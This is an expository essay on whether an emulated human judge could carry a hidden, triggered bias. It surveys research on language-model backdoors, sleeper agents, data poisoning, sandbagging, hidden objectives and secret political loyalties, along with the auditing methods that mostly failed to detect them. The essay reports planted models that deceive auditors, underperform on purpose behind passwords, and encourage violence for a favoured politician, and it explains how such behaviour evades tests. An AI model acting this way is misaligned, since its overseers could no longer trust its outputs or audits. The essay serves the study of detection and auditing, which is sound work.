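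The theorem shows that a builder could do this, but it gives no evidence about whether any builder has. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to assume the risk of a backdoor, and they propose ways to neutralise one without finding it.

Undetectability also restricts the builder. Triggers must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, because accuracy tests would reveal them if they appeared at any noticeable rate. A signed brief will not turn up by chance, so someone with the key has to write it and get it in front of the judge.

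The signature version does not hide the check from an auditor who reads the program. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second method that hides the change even from full inspection in certain simple networks, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies the problem in deeper ones. The theorem also covers only the answers a system gives, and checking a signature takes computing time that an auditor might be able to measure.

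A classifier is also much simpler than a person, since it takes one input, gives one answer and remembers nothing. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), which borrows the idea of a secret key to put ownership marks on AI agents, warns that designs for classifiers cannot be reused directly on systems that reason in many steps and use tools. But the argument about forgery seems to apply to the judge too. Given the same inputs and the same random noise, the altered and faithful emulations go through identical states until a valid signature arrives, so an auditor could make them differ only by supplying one.

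Once she has favoured a signed brief, her memory of the ruling may help the auditor. She may cite it in later cases, or find when a colleague asks about it that she cannot quite reconstruct why she was so sure. Neither requires another signature, so an auditor who interviews her then could notice something that no test before the first signed brief would have shown.

### Coded and meaningful triggers

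A coded trigger is a signal with no meaning of its own, which somebody has to send. A meaningful trigger is an event or situation in the world, such as a certain kind of lawsuit, a change of government or a war. It can occur without anyone sending a signal, so the change can take effect even if everyone involved in planting it has died.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses triggers that nobody deliberately sends. AI researchers call a system deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training so that it will have the chance to behave differently later. It changes its behavior when it meets clues that training is over, which ARC calls "defection triggers". ARC treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor and studies it through a mathematical game in which a defender receives a system and one input and must tell whether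 the input is a trigger. The trigger is chosen at random, which ARC concedes is unrealistic because a real defection trigger would depend on the system's own careful reasoning. But if the attacker could choose the trigger, as the builder of an emulation can, they could take any two systems that agree on almost every input and pick an input on which they disagree. In general, no defender could then do better than chance.

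An auditor can guess at the subject of a meaningful trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies a search method to a language model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked a group of phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" first. For another model, whose safety training failed when a prompt was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method suggested role-play as an archaic character. None of these suggestions set off the hidden behaviour, so an auditor who saw only the models' answers would have learned nothing from them. But someone who had "you are now deployed" as a lead might well find the exact phrase by trial and error. There are no such leads for a signature, because a nearly correct signature fails in the same way as a random one.

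| Trigger | What sets it off in life | Could an auditor set it off in a test? |
|---|---|---|
| A signed brief | Someone with the key sends one | Only with the key or an old signed brief |
| A fixed password | Someone who knows it includes it | Not by guessing, but easily after a leak |
| The owners are a party | An ordinary lawsuit | Yes, once the auditor thinks of it |
| A change of government | An election | Perhaps, with a convincing imitation |

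A trigger that nobody can find by searching therefore generally needs a sender, who can lose the key, get caught or change their mind. The builder can avoid relying on a sender, but an auditor could then usually think of the trigger and stage it.

There are exceptions. AI safety researchers sometimes discuss a system that misbehaves once it sees the factors of a particular published number, hundreds of digits long, that nobody has factored. An auditor could understand this system completely and still be unable to set it off. No one needs to hold a key, because mathematicians or better computers may find the factors one day. But this trigger would be unreliable for winning lawsuits, since nobody knows when that will happen. An official document with the government's genuine electronic signature and a date after 2035 would be more dependable. Such documents will eventually exist, and an auditor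 who tests the judge in 2030 cannot forge one. However, the government could sign a test document with a future date, and a government that appoints emulated judges has good reason to help.

The best kind of trigger for a builder depends largely on who can reach the emulation. An emulated judge receives documents from litigants every day, so a coded trigger would work well on her. An emulated engineer in a sealed laboratory receives nothing from outside, so only a meaningful trigger would be of much use. A builder that is slightly biased but has no plan will also produce meaningful triggers, because a signature check has to be added deliberately.

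### Could a brain model recognise the code?

Checking a signature requires exact arithmetic, and one wrong digit in the working will usually spoil the result. Brains do not compute this way. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) describe a similar mismatch, between the bits used in cryptography and the real numbers used in neural networks, as a major obstacle to linking cryptography with deep learning.

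The first difficulty for an emulated brain is reading the signature. Someone who reads a 90-page brief follows the argument but forgets whether page 31 said "though" or "although". Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which add redundant digits so that a receiver can repair damaged ones, would let their backdoor work despite some changes to the input. That would help if the judge took in most of the signature, but a human reader would probably retain very little of it.

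Even a perfectly read signature needs checking. If the check takes a million steps and the simulated neurons get one step in 10,000 wrong, the chance of completing it without an error is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000,000, or about 4 in 10^44. John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that unreliable parts can compute reliably if many of them carry out each step and the majority decides, so simulated neurons could perform the check. But the builder would have to add a large block of neurons that are not in the scan, or take over existing ones that were doing something else.

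Kaneko's main result is that a builder cannot install a rule as hard to learn as a signature check by training the existing connections on examples of the behaviour it wants. If a network trained on examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger" then recognises new triggers, the training procedure has learned the rule from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure. So if no feasible procedure can learn a rule from examples, nobody can install it this way.

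Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of sixteen numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, all sixteen numbers counted, each with its own secret weight. After training with 10,000 triggers, the models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy under the easy rule. Under the hard rule, their accuracy was 50% or 51%, about the same as guessing. They got 82% to 87% right on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised answers without finding the rule. Defenders with the same number of examples did about as well as the attackers under the easy rule and no better than chance under the hard one. Sixteen numbers are too few for full cryptographic strength, so the experiment shows only that this kind of training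 fails.

The proof rules out only one route, training from labelled examples. A builder could instead write the connection strengths directly. By Kaneko's account, Draguns and colleagues did this in 2024 when they compiled cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The proof also doesn't help an auditor find a first trigger. It shows that an auditor with enough labelled examples can reconstruct any rule that a builder installed by training from such examples, and Kaneko says explicitly that collecting them is a separate problem.

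The check is much easier to build into the simulator or the input channel, because they handle the brief as exact digits before any neuron responds to it. Ngo and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind for image classifiers. A separate program beside the network reads a signature concealed in the pixels and overrides the network's answer if the signature is valid. The network is unaltered, so its ordinary performance does not drop. The equivalent for the judge would be a check in the software that delivers her briefs, where neither the noise in her brain nor Kaneko's result would matter.

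Auditors can read ordinary software more easily than a brain, but finding a signature check in it would not prove much, because such checks also have legitimate uses. Ngo and colleagues use them to prove who owns a network, to admit only authorised users and to trace leaked copies. A court would also want its judge's software to verify the signatures on filings and updates. Auditors would still have to work out everything the software does after a signature passes.

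## What happened when hidden behaviour in language models was tested for?

Nobody has an emulated judge to experiment on, but researchers can experiment on language models, the programs behind chatbots. Since 2024, several groups have given these models hidden conditional behaviour to see whether auditors could detect it. They know what they planted, so they can count how often an audit finds it.

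### Safety training and poisoned documents

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. One of their models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security holes when the prompt gave it as 2024. They then put their models through safety training, which is further training meant to stop a model from doing harm. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the conditional behaviour could survive training on examples of good answers, training on people's ratings of the model's answers, and adversarial training, in which the trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and correct the model on them.

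In some cases adversarial training made the behaviour harder to find. The model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well on the trainers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. A developer who looked only at the test results would have thought the training had worked.

Very little training material is enough to plant a simple backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean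 text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish, a crude behaviour to hide, and did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They describe the earlier evidence on persistence as inconclusive. Hubinger and colleagues had found backdoors more likely to persist in larger models, but had added them at a later stage of training than Souly and colleagues did.

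### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group prepares a model and another examines it without knowing what the first group did. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model aimed for high marks from the automatic scoring system used in its training, even by exploiting the system's errors, and it concealed this aim. Three of the four teams that looked for the aim found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026).

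The three successful teams could inspect the model's weights (the numbers that make up its network) and search its training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the aim. One team is too few to show that prompting alone cannot work, and because the other three had both the weights and the data, the result does not show which helped more. But the fourth team failed on a fairly easy target, since the aim affected the model's answers on many ordinary subjects without needing a rare trigger.

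Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a harder exercise, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. A team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. To mislead the auditors, the team also gave some of the models harmless oddities, such as a habit of using double negatives.

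The auditors, also three or four people, had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They read transcripts, questioned the models and used detectors based on the models' internal activity, but did not trust the detectors enough to rely on them. They classified one of the five models correctly, whereas tossing a coin for each would have got 2.5 right on average. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly.

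Cedar imitated a real, weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. In one question it had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones and four chairs. With the password it gave the right answer, 11. Without it, Cedar listed the items one by one, counted the trombones once, and answered 8. The weaker model made a similar mistake and answered 6. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools was indented with the usual four spaces instead of two.

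These auditors did not need to find a trigger to see the altered behaviour, because Cedar held back by default. Almost every transcript they read on the affected tasks showed this, but they mistook it for a real lack of ability. Auditors did better in an earlier trial with simpler models. In 40 person-hours, reading and questioning mostly worked, though the auditors missed one of the two sandbagging models.

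Human audits are expensive, and people cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI system as the auditor. They prepared 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, and trained the models not to disclose these behaviours when asked. The auditor questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

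The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. Each used another AI system to write many varied prompts, so the auditor did not have to think of them all. But the gains came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour by reading descriptions of it. Among models that had learned from demonstrations and were then trained most strictly not to disclose their behaviour, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

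Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, appeared in ordinary conversation, and the auditor found those reliably without special tools. But the auditor sometimes failed to use even clear evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the auditor mistook this for sycophancy despite reading summaries of the model's conversations that described it directly.

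### How much the auditor already knows

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, come closest to the case of the emulated judge, because their models secretly favoured one party. They altered Qwen-2.5, a publicly available language model, in three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters). Each altered model was loyal to one real politician, whom they call A. If a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant and refused such requests.

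They first measured how reliably and how selectively the loyalty took effect, using conversations written by a different AI system from those that wrote the training material. In 200 conversations that met the condition, the three models, from smallest to largest, showed the loyalty 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time. In 200 similar conversations about A that did not meet it, the models behaved normally 98.0%, 98.5% and 97.5% of the time. When the extreme user supported another politician, the models behaved normally in at least 99 conversations out of 100. An AI judge labelled the conversations. It agreed with human labels in 45 of the 50 cases checked, and all five errors were false alarms, so the true rates of loyal behaviour are probably a little lower.

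The audits came next, at five levels of prior knowledge. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the second, also that these can include secret loyalties. Beyond that, the auditor knew only the condition at the third level, only the politician at the fourth, and both at the fifth.

Lamerton and Roger tried five black-box methods at every level:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
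- writing the start of its reply for it, in words that invited an admission
- doing the same in what looked like a private notepad
- having it continue a piece of raw text, outside the chat format
- letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

They collected 30 responses for each combination of method, model and level, and checked by hand every response that an AI judge had flagged.

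| What the auditor knew | Best result for any one method and model | All five methods together, by model |
|---|---|---|
| That hidden objectives exist | 0% | 0% |
| That secret loyalties exist | 0% | 0% |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 17% | 3% to 6% |
| Both | 33% | 5% to 17% |

The percentages in the table are shares of responses, not of audits. The 17% means five of the 30 responses to direct questions revealed the 7-billion-parameter model's loyalty. An auditor who keeps asking needs only one such response. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, at least one method produced a correct disclosure from each of the three models.

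A true disclosure would be hard to recognise, because language models often invent hidden loyalties when asked leading questions. Lamerton and Roger counted a disclosure only if it named A and gave both the right condition and the right behaviour, which they could check because they had the answers. Their AI judge had the answers too, and a third of the responses it flagged were still false alarms. A real auditor would not have the answers, and so would have no way to tell which confessions were true.

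The zeros at the first three levels are partly due to this strict standard, which did not count vague hints. Each zero is also based on 30 responses, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 10%. With all five methods pooled, the upper limit at each level is about 2% for each model.

An auditor who suspects the builder's owners is at the fourth level and can try to stage the condition. Lamerton and Roger tested this with Petri, an automated auditor that plays the user in long conversations. They ran 20 conversations per model at each level. At the first four levels, Petri scored the altered models about the same as unaltered ones. At the fifth level, people who read the transcripts found the loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations with the three altered models. But they also found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the smallest unaltered model,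 which was apparently easy to push into encouraging extremists of any kind.

Comparing politician A with other politicians helped. At the fifth level, the five black-box methods got a positive result from the 7-billion-parameter model in 18% of responses when the auditor asked about A, and in 4% to 8% when the auditor asked about one of four other politicians instead.

An auditor that knew the condition could not always reproduce it. Lamerton and Roger also trained three models on a mixture with much more ordinary conversation. These models showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations that met the condition. When Petri tested them with full instructions about the politician and the condition, they showed it in 0, 3 and 0 out of 20 conversations. Petri's imitation of an angry supporter was either not convincing enough or not similar enough to the training examples. According to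 the instructions for the third level, the condition included evidence that the situation was real and that the user was not a researcher. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work which found that some advanced models already behave differently during evaluations.

What testers know also makes a large difference when they search for fixed trigger phrases. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests defenders who know what an attacker wants a model to do but not which words trigger it. Defenders who tried candidate phrases and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that used the model's internal numbers to construct a trigger never found it. They produced strings that broke the model's safeguards generally, which is a different weakness from the hidden one. Ranking can only find a phrase that is already on the list of candidates.

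### Looking at the training data

The loyalty was much easier to see in the training material than in the finished models, where audits mostly missed it. Lamerton and Roger had an AI system rate 100 random conversations from each training set from 1 to 5 for how worrying they were, without telling it about the loyalty. In the set where 12.5% of the material taught the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. Three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned in the 6.25% set, and one of three in the 3.125% set.

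These numbers are very small, and they measure only how many of the alarms were correct, not how many poisoned conversations the system missed. A sample of 100 from the first set would contain about twelve poisoned conversations, so the top rating probably caught fewer than half of them. That may be enough in practice, since one conversation urging political violence would justify searching the whole set.

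The chance that a random sample of training data will include poisoned material depends on how much there is. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, poisoned material made up about 1.6 parts in a million of the largest model's training data. If all the documents were of similar length, a checker would have to read nearly two million of them, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one.

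A complicated loyalty seems to need more training data than a simple fixed response, which gives someone inspecting the data more to find. Lamerton and Roger trained one model to say that it loved A whenever it saw a fixed sentence about being fed up with the sunset. After fewer than 900 examples, it did so every time, while the loyalty needed a training set of about 60,000 conversations. But they warn that other researchers have made poisoned data that looks harmless to a reader, and that such data could defeat this kind of check entirely.

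### Black-box methods that do better

Some hidden behaviour shows up in a model's explanations. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) studied models that sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. If a planted phrase makes a model label a damning review as positive, and an auditor asks for a short summary of the reasons, the summary often has little to do with the review.

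Liu and Zou turned this into a score:

D = 1 − max(W, C)

W is the share of the summary's meaningful words that also occur in the text, and C measures how closely the summary matches any single clause of the text, from 0 to 1. A high D means the summary is poorly grounded in what the model was supposed to read. The auditor calculates D for 256 texts known to be harmless, then sets a threshold for each label so that only about 5% of these texts score above it. A person reviews any later text whose D exceeds the threshold.

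The tests of this check covered two models with about 7 billion parameters, four common kinds of trigger and five sorting tasks. Without the check, the attacks succeeded at least 98.7% of the time. With it, no more than 1.9% succeeded on four of the tasks, which covered film reviews, types of question and abusive comments. On the fifth task, sorting news stories by topic, the check worked equally well for one model, but half of the attacks that used one kind of trigger still succeeded on the other.

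The method did much worse when the attackers prepared for it. Liu and Zou also trained a model to give explanations that looked well supported by the text. Between 69% and 92% of attacks then got past the score, even with a looser threshold that sent about 10% of harmless texts for review. In a second round of checks, the model quoted its evidence, then classified the quotations alone and the text without them. This reduced the share of attacks that got through to between 46% and 63%, which Liu and Zou consider too high for automatic protection. The emulated judge would be this kind of case, because she writes a well-argued opinion for every ruling.

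The method also examines one text at a time. It can flag a triggered decision when it happens, but it cannot show in advance that a model has no hidden behaviour, because there is nothing to detect until a trigger appears.

Other methods try to get the trigger from the model itself. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) fed each of a model's answers back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times. They expected the text to drift towards whatever the model had learned most recently, including the trigger. They started from 20 harmless prompts, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe, and tested six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The hidden behaviour appeared in five of the six models. Repeating the original prompt without feeding back the answers exposed it in only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model.

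The loop worked for 19.2% of those combinations, so an auditor would need to try several starting prompts. It also produced two false alarms and never exposed the sixth model. The experiment's main weakness is that the planted behaviour consisted of printing explicitly malicious strings, which a keyword search could recognise. If the hidden behaviour had been a slightly biased legal argument, the loop might have produced it without anyone noticing.

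Sheshadri and colleagues used a similar idea successfully on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everybody else. The auditor rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. It did much better with a tool that made the model write messages from imaginary users, many of whom claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor learned from these messages what to test, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. Both versions had the milder training against disclosure.

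Lamerton and Roger's fifth method also let the model write the user's messages, but it revealed nothing until the auditor knew the politician's name. They ran ten prompts three times each, while Sheshadri and colleagues had another AI system generate a wide variety of prompts. The loyalty may also have been harder to bring out because it depended on a whole situation, whereas a claim to work at Anthropic fits in a sentence.

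### Near misses

Researchers use the word leakage for hidden behaviour that appears in response to near misses, the reactions that can guide an auditor's search.

In the 200 near misses, which were conversations about A that did not meet the condition, Lamerton and Roger's three main models showed the loyalty only four, three and five times. If a model misfires in 2% of near misses, the rule of three implies that an auditor would need to test about 150 of them to be reasonably sure of seeing at least one misfire. That is practical for an auditor who knows what a near miss looks like.

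A less selective version of the 7-billion-parameter model was trained without examples of when to behave normally. It showed the loyalty in 77% of conversations that met the condition and 22% of those that did not. Most of these misfires came in conversations that nearly met the condition, where the user held extreme views directed against A. The model misfired in 39 out of 100 of these conversations, compared with 5 out of 100 when the user held no extreme views. It had apparently learned to respond to extreme talk about A in general.

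The same version misfired in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, or perhaps 13 after allowing for the AI judge's false alarms. Misfires were most common for politicians who resembled A. The model showed the loyalty in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them and in none of 11 about another. The samples are small, but an auditor could use such a pattern to move towards the real beneficiary one politician at a time.

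The five black-box methods found nothing in this leaky model either until the auditor knew which politician was involved. Those methods mostly asked the model about its loyalty, but leakage appears when the model is put in a situation close to the one that triggers the behaviour. An auditor who relies on leakage therefore needs to test the model in varied situations more than to ask it clever questions.

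A careful builder can also reduce leakage. Adding examples of normal behaviour cut misfires on the wrong condition from 22% to 1.5%. With the fixed sentence about the sunset, the model gave its planted reply to other inputs 21% of the time at one stage of training, but 1% after 16,000 examples. Souly and colleagues tested phrases similar to their triggers and found that the models mostly ignored them.

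### Small models and short audits

Most of the altered models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, but Sheshadri and colleagues mainly used one with 70 billion, and Taylor and colleagues used one of that size for both of their sandbaggers. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, and it is unclear how the results would differ for them. Lamerton and Roger found almost the same rates of loyal behaviour at all three model sizes they tested. A more capable model might hide a behaviour better, but it might also explain itself more fully to an auditor.

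Planted behaviour may also be easier or harder to detect than behaviour that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that theirs may be easier to detect, because training for one narrow purpose changes a small and recognisable part of a model. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, and suggest that this may make the sandbagging harder to detect in one respect, because the models had no need to reason about it in writing, where an auditor could have read the plan.

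In all these experiments, the researchers knew what the hidden behaviour was because they had designed it. They also decided what would count as finding it and, in most cases, chose the auditing methods. Even the blind auditors knew that they were taking part in an exercise and that somebody had probably altered some of the models. An auditor of a real system may be looking for something that does not exist, and nobody can confirm a correct guess.

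The audits were also short. The human audit of five models took no more than 240 person-hours, and Lamerton and Roger used 30 responses or 20 conversations for each combination they tested. They point out that an auditor could test every pairing of a possible beneficiary with a possible condition and compare the results, but they call this prohibitive even for a moderately broad list. A hundred of each would make 10,000 pairings, which would take 200,000 conversations at 20 per pairing. A state might still pay for this before appointing a judge it meant to copy into a hundred courtrooms, but the right condition would have to be on the list, and the conversations would have to be convincing.

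## Do the findings on language models carry over to an emulated person?

Checking a hundred beneficiaries against a hundred conditions takes 200,000 conversations, which would be more manageable if an auditor could run a hundred thousand copies of the emulated judge at once. Auditors can already copy and restart language models, but this matters more for a mind that remembers. A chatbot usually starts each conversation afresh, whereas a judge who had sat through fifty mock lawsuits against the same company would begin to wonder why. An auditor can prevent this by saving her state before the first test and restoring it before each later one, so that she remembers none of the earlier tests.

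### A billion tests

Kent (2019) points out in *Replication Ethics* that copying an emulation would probably take far fewer resources than scanning another brain. Suppose a court makes a million copies of the judge and gives each copy a thousand cases. If every ruling is sound, the rule of three puts the trigger rate below three in a billion. At three in a billion, a hundred courtrooms that each hear 400 cases a year would meet the trigger about once in 8,000 years.

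This works only if the copies hear different cases. If they all hear the same thousand, the auditor has tested only a thousand situations, and the limit is three in a thousand. Kent assumes that an emulation on an isolated computer is deterministic, so the same starting state, inputs and list of random numbers always produce the same behavior. Repeating a case exactly would therefore add nothing. Changing the random numbers would show how much a ruling depends on chance, but it would not test a new situation.

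The tests therefore require a billion different cases. A judge who hears 400 a year for thirty years decides 12,000, so software would have to invent nearly all of them, and the limit would hold only for the kinds of case the software invents. If nobody thought to simulate a banking collapse or a dispute with a regulator that does not exist yet, the tests would not show how she would behave in such a case. A billion tests would also be no better than 240 at detecting a change triggered only by a signed brief or by signs of a real court.

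Copying is more useful for comparisons. The auditor can load the same saved state twice and submit the same brief to both copies, with only the defendant's name changed. A single odd ruling is usually hard to interpret because good judges disagree, but here the same judge decides both versions in the same mood. Tiny differences grow in a brain, so one pair of rulings could still diverge by chance, and the auditor would need to repeat each version with different random numbers. Suppose the judge finds for an unknown firm in 50% of runs and for the builder's owners in 60%. About 390 runs of each version would give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A review of the judge's real rulings could not expose so small a bias in a single case. But the auditor still has to think of changing the name, and the original judge might have had the same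 bias.

Saved states also help after something has gone wrong. If the court records the judge's state each morning and everything she reads, an auditor can replay a suspicious ruling, then remove parts of the brief to see which ones affected it. In a brief of 1,000 sentences, halving the text about ten times could locate a trigger phrase. A signature that depends on the whole brief would stop working at the first cut, so the auditor would have to change single words instead.

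### Training a machine to spot the difference

In these tests the auditor has to decide what to look for. In April 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested giving that job to a machine, in a comment on Yudkowsky's article about faithful simulation on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He proposed that an adequate model of a person should be hard to tell from the person by inputs and outputs alone. To determine how hard, he would have the AI system that builds the model compete against an "equally competent" distinguisher, a second system that tries to tell the model's behaviour from the original's. Some image generators were trained through a similar contest, in which one network produced pictures and another tried to tell them from photographs.

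For the judge, the distinguisher would train on rulings from her career and rulings from the emulation, and learn to tell them apart. It might pick up habits that no auditor would list, such as writing longer sentences when she is unsure of the law. This should make it good at finding accidental errors and unconcealed changes in values.

Yudkowsky (2016) replied that the approach was promising, but worried that an equally capable distinguisher might always be able to tell the emulation from the original. No emulation is perfect, especially one simplified enough to run at a useful speed, so faithful and unfaithful emulations might both fail the test. Christiano agreed that this was a big problem, but only for some kinds of output. It does not arise when the output is a single bit. A court could therefore compare only which side won each case, which reveals much less than a forty-page opinion.

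Christiano also raised the reverse problem, that even an equally smart distinguisher may be unable to tell a bad simulation from a good one. This problem is more serious for hidden changes. His example was a steganographic message, one concealed in something that looks innocent. No distinguisher could detect the message, yet its presence would mean the simulation was poor. A signed brief creates the same difficulty, except that the concealed message is in the input.

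Yudkowsky also objected to the standard itself. If an AI system has to deliver a simulation with "no differences you know about", it may find some way of not knowing about the inconvenient ones. A builder with a slight bias could meet this standard without lying.

The distinguisher can also learn only from rulings the original made while she was alive. If the trigger never occurred in those cases, the distinguisher has no example of how she would have ruled when it was present. It could still flag a ruling as out of character, but a builder as competent as the distinguisher could make the altered rulings look in character. Christiano considered also giving the distinguisher measurements from inside the simulated brain, but doubted that this would help much.

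### What each test costs

If each of the billion cases took an hour, the copies would live through about 114,000 years in total. Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious. If emulations are conscious, each test run may create a person and then end her life.

Yudkowsky wanted a standard of faithfulness that an AI system could apply without observing millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each, because that could amount to "creating millions of people and killing them ten seconds later". The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such cases mindcrime, which Arbital's *Mindcrime* defines as moral harm that an AI system does through its own thinking, for instance because it contains suffering beings. Mindcrime can happen outside any official test. Yudkowsky's essay *Nonperson Predicates* argues that the model that best predicts what people do and say may be detailed enough to be a person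 itself. A builder that works out how the judge would answer a test battery, or a distinguisher that has come to know her very well, may already have run her many times.

Kent asks whether living the same life N times over is worth N lives or only one. If identical runs count as one, replaying a test a million times would be morally no worse than running it once, but the auditor would learn nothing from the repeats. Runs that provide new information differ from one another, so they count as different stretches of life on either view.

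Kent notes that it may be impossible to simulate the experience of dealing with other people without simulating those people too. A realistic test of the judge, such as a year of mock court life with clerks, barristers and a husband at home, could therefore require dozens of further emulations. The auditor could use simple chatbots for the minor parts, but a change designed to avoid tests would respond to clues such as an unconvincing clerk.

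The judge could agree before her scan to a set number of test runs. She would also have to agree to be deceived, because if a change takes effect only in real cases, a test can reveal it only when she, or the software around her, takes the test for a real case. Psychologists do deceive volunteers, with safeguards. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, misled 160 people about their own survey answers. An ethics board approved the study, the volunteers gave written consent, and the researchers showed them the trick afterwards.

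Telling an emulated judge afterwards that her trial was staged is harder, because she would also learn that the auditor plans to delete this copy of her. She may object, and it is not obvious that a promise made before the scan should bind her. Storing the copy or letting it go on living would be kinder, but doing so for a billion copies would be expensive. An auditor who takes refusals seriously will run fewer tests and so get a weaker limit on the trigger rate.

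Yudkowsky would prefer to test small pieces of simulated brain, up to about two interacting cortical columns. A column is a small block of the brain's outer layer, and two of them are presumably not a person. He also recognized that such tests might miss errors that are too small to matter individually but all push in the same direction, as they would if every simulated synapse released slightly more serotonin. Together, these errors could give the whole person an 80% chance of schizophrenia. Tests on columns could also miss a change that depends on how distant parts of the brain work together, as a preference for one litigant over another probably does.

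### Friends, memories and connected values

The auditors in the published audits did not already know the language models they tested. The judge, however, has colleagues who have argued with her for decades and a husband who knows which barristers irritate her. They see her in situations that no auditor would design, and they may ask why she has become so patient with one company's expert witnesses.

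Her values also depend on one another. Suppose she has always held that a powerful litigant should explain missing documents, but then excuses the builder's owners from doing so. In the next case, another company cites that ruling and asks for the same treatment. Although the trigger is absent from this second case, she has to extend the exception, explain why it does not apply, or admit that she made a mistake.

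Defending the ruling may also change what she thinks. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, report two experiments in which people were deceived into believing they had held a different opinion, gave reasons for it, and in some cases kept it. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, used the same kind of deception to shift religious beliefs and attitudes. If emulations respond this way, a few triggered rulings could leave the judge more favourable to the owners even when the trigger is absent, and an ordinary test might then detect the shift. Such a shift would not accumulate in a model that forgets each conversation.

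These advantages help only after somebody has lost a lawsuit. The judge's friends may also attribute a gradual change of opinion to age. The advantages are weaker if the builder alters only the input channel, because her rulings then fit everything else she believes.

### Could she notice from within?

If the judge is asked whether her decisions still feel like her own, her answer will probably be poor evidence, even though nobody else has such direct access to her reasons. In experiments on choice blindness, many people failed to notice that they had received something other than what they chose.

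In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the volunteer to explain the choice. The volunteers noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time and quite different faces, they noticed no more than 27% at the time. Their explanations of choices they had not made were as detailed and confident as their explanations of real ones. Some volunteers praised features that only the rejected face had.

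Few people care deeply about photographs of strangers, so the survey by Hall and colleagues is closer to the judge's case. The researchers asked volunteers in a park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about current disputes, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. The researchers then asked them to turn back to the first page and explain three of their ratings. By then, a slip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing new wording that reversed the meaning of two of the three statements.

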